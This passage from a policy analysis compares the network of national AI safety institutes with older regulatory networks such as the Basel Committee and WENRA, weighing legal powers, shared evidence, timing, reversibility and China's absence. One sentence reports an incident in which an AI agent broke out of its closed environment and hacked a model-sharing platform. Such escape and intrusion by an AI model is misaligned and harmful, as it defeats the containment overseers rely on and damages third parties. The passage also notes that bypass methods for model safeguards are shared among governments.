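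The British can offer expertise instead. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the UK institute's tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, and that several other national institutes and some American evaluators use its testing software. This expertise gives the Americans a reason to cooperate, but a weaker one than a licence would, because they can also hire their own testers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed an American-led forum that would use access to frontier models to make countries and companies comply with its standards. In such a forum, most members of the AI institutes' network would have to follow standards set by others.

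### Evidence that members may share

The older networks found a way to share commercially secret information. Securities regulators, for instance, exchange bank records under strict limits on how the recipient may use them. The networks cooperated much less successfully on national security. European nuclear regulators left sabotage out of their stress tests, and IOSCO's memorandum lets a regulator refuse a request on grounds of "essential national interest".

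In AI, the two kinds of secrecy overlap. A report that shows a model can break into a widely used operating system, and includes the prompts that made it do so, is both a safety finding and a set of instructions for an attacker. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how the question of who may use frontier models is moving from open politics into national security.

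Under the American framework, a company that takes part gives the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government's access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements (order quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). According to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), the government also wants to work with companies to choose some of these partners, who would help protect critical infrastructure. The order has no public criteria for trusted partners, so a foreign institute can't tell whether it could be one.

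The public doesn't know whether the framework forbids sharing models with other governments. The White House finalised it in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments as an open question on 13 October, two days after the news that Britain could have early access again. The White House has shown that it can restrict sharing by asking, whether or not the framework forbids it.

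Even a rule that only puts American testing first can leave allies with little time to test. Suppose a company finishes a model six weeks before its planned launch. The British government would have 42 days to test it if it could start immediately, but only 12 if it had to wait for a 30-day American review.

The June export controls had already made some foreign governments doubt whether they could depend on the United States, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). A government that fears losing access may prefer to build its own testing capacity or models rather than rely on a partner's results.

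Members could still share a good deal with the right safeguards. The Canadian paper suggests publishing general findings, giving sensitive ones to trusted governments and sending full details of a weakness to the developer. It names the network's members as suitable recipients even for methods of bypassing a model's protections. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) also commits the two countries to sharing more information on frontier risks and to exploring coordinated evaluations. But sharing is easiest between two close allies, and all three leading companies are American or American-owned. The analogy holds for methods and some results, but governments are most likely to withhold the most important findings.

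### Enough time to agree

A negotiation like the one over Basel III would be too slow for frontier AI. Agreeing the main text took just over two years, and that was the fastest of the Basel Committee's big capital negotiations. Anthropic had Mythos 5 on the market by June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 by September. If new versions keep arriving every three months, about nine would appear during a negotiation of that length. A joint review like the one European regulators gave the NUWARD reactor would also be too slow. That review took a year to cover six subjects, while the American framework allows up to 30 days for a model.

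A network's slowness matters less for rules that don't depend on a particular model. The Basel Committee didn't have to renegotiate its capital ratio each time a bank made a new kind of loan, and advice to report the uncertainty of a test score should still apply in five years. Networks can also move quickly when they have existing work to build on. WENRA drafted the specification for Europe's nuclear stress tests the month after the Fukushima accident.

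Most of the analogy holds for procedures. It fails for the tests themselves and for any threshold that marks a model as dangerous, because both could be out of date before ten governments had approved them. Banks had years to find ways around the Basel Committee's 1988 risk weights before the committee replaced them, and the committee at least knew that banks would change little from one year to the next.

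### A chance to undo mistakes

A supervisor that let a bank run short of capital can make the bank raise more. A medicines regulator can recall a bad batch of tablets, although it can't help patients who have already taken them.

AI models differ in this respect. Most leading models run on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can switch them off or restrict who uses them, as happened with Mythos and Fable in June. But some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that the model needs to run. Anyone can then download a copy. The EU can order the company to withdraw the model, but the company can't delete the copies on other people's computers.

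The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

The delay before open models catch up with closed ones does give institutes some warning. If they discovered a dangerous ability in a closed model released in January, they could expect open models to match it between May and August, and governments could use those months to repair vulnerable software. Many other regulators deal with harm they can't reverse. Nuclear regulators can't undo a meltdown, so they examine a reactor before it starts and keep inspecting it afterwards. Institutes should likewise test open models before release, but an institute that depends on consent has no legal power to delay a developer that refuses.

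### The main powers inside

China has belonged to the Basel Committee since 2009 and the ICH since 2017. It isn't one of the ten members of the network of AI institutes, although it is the only country outside the network with companies close to the frontier.

In the 1980s, bank regulators faced a rivalry between American and Japanese banks, and they brought Japan in before they finished the capital accord. The United States now has a similar rivalry with China over AI, and American officials worry that strict rules would make the country lose its lead. Axios reports that President Trump first delayed the June order for this reason. But no network of AI institutes includes both countries, and CAISI describes countering authoritarian influence as one of its reasons for taking part in the existing network.

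In terms of the earlier payoff tables, if the ten members promised to hold back dangerous models, the most important non-member would still be free to relax its rules. American companies would then have a good argument against the promise.

The Basel Committee wrote two capital accords without China, but Chinese banks were not yet competing seriously with the members' banks when it agreed the first one. A better argument that AI institutes can work without China is that they do not need its permission to study models whose weights are public. The UK institute could download and test DeepSeek V4-Pro, but it needed Anthropic's agreement to see Mythos 5.1. China's absence therefore does little harm to the work on measurement, at least while its companies keep publishing their weights. Any agreement to hold back frontier models would be much weaker without China.

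### A shared failure

Herstatt's collapse led to the creation of the Basel Committee, and the 2008 financial crisis led to most of Basel III in about two years. Supervisors learned from these failures that a decision in one country, or the failure to make one, could damage banks in another.

Governments have mostly responded on their own to the alarming AI incidents of 2026. When Anthropic revealed in April how good its Mythos model was at hacking, the United States issued a domestic order and then imposed controls on foreign access. In July, an OpenAI agent broke out of its closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Next Web. In October, President Trump's AI task force told developers to report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

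Regulators can form networks without a disaster, as the ICN, the ICH and WENRA did, and competition agencies aligned their merger rules mainly because it saved work. Failures seem to matter most when a rule is expensive, since they make it harder for firms and politicians to defend delay. The AI institutes can therefore improve their methods without waiting for a catastrophe, but they may not get governments to agree on costly limits without one. Even a catastrophe might not lead to cooperation. The failure of Herstatt, a mid-sized bank, mainly put money at risk, whereas after an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, a government might cut off access to its models before it considered sharing them.

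### What if the Basel Committee of the 1970s is the fairer comparison?

Defenders of the AI institutes' network can object that it is only two years old, while the organisations it is being compared with have had decades to grow. The Basel Committee also had few members and no agreed measure of capital in its first years. The objection is worth testing against each condition separately.

| Condition | Basel Committee in the mid-1970s | AI institutes' network in late 2026 |
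|---|---|---|
| Legal power at home | Members already supervised banks | Clear for the EU; uncertain or missing for most others |
| Settled measure | No common one; national methods differed widely | No common one; guidance on one kind of test |
| Firms in many countries | Most members had international banks | Nearly all the leaders are American or Chinese |
| Shareable evidence | Bank secrecy was an obstacle | Commercial and security secrets are both obstacles |
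| Time | Thirteen years from first meeting to capital accord | New models within months |
| Reversibility | Supervisors could close a bank or demand more capital | Possible for closed models, not for open ones |
| Main powers inside | The leading Western financial centres and Japan | China outside |
| Shared failure | Herstatt and Franklin National | Incidents, but no joint response |

The objection is right that a common measure is missing. In 1977, though, nobody would have called the committee a failure for lacking a common ratio. Its small membership may even have helped. By this standard, the AI institutes have done fairly well to agree on a method for automated tests within 20 months of their first meeting.

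The Basel Committee's first major achievement depended on conditions that the AI institutes lack. Seven months after its first meeting, the committee agreed the Concordat, which divided the supervision of a bank's foreign offices between home and host regulators. Both already had legal duties towards those offices and only needed to decide who would do what. The September dispute over British testing was also about the roles of home and host. An AI version of the Concordat might set out which institute tests a new model first, how long the others have to wait and which results they receive. The United States would have to accept limits on its control over American models, and the other nine members could offer it much less in return than the German and American bank supervisors could offer each other.

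The Basel Committee is also a misleading example because we already know it succeeded. Other early efforts stalled. The FSB and IOSCO never finished their method for identifying dangerous investment funds. The EU and the United States barely used their 1998 annex on drug factory inspections until the FDA had clearer powers and had spent years assessing European inspectorates.
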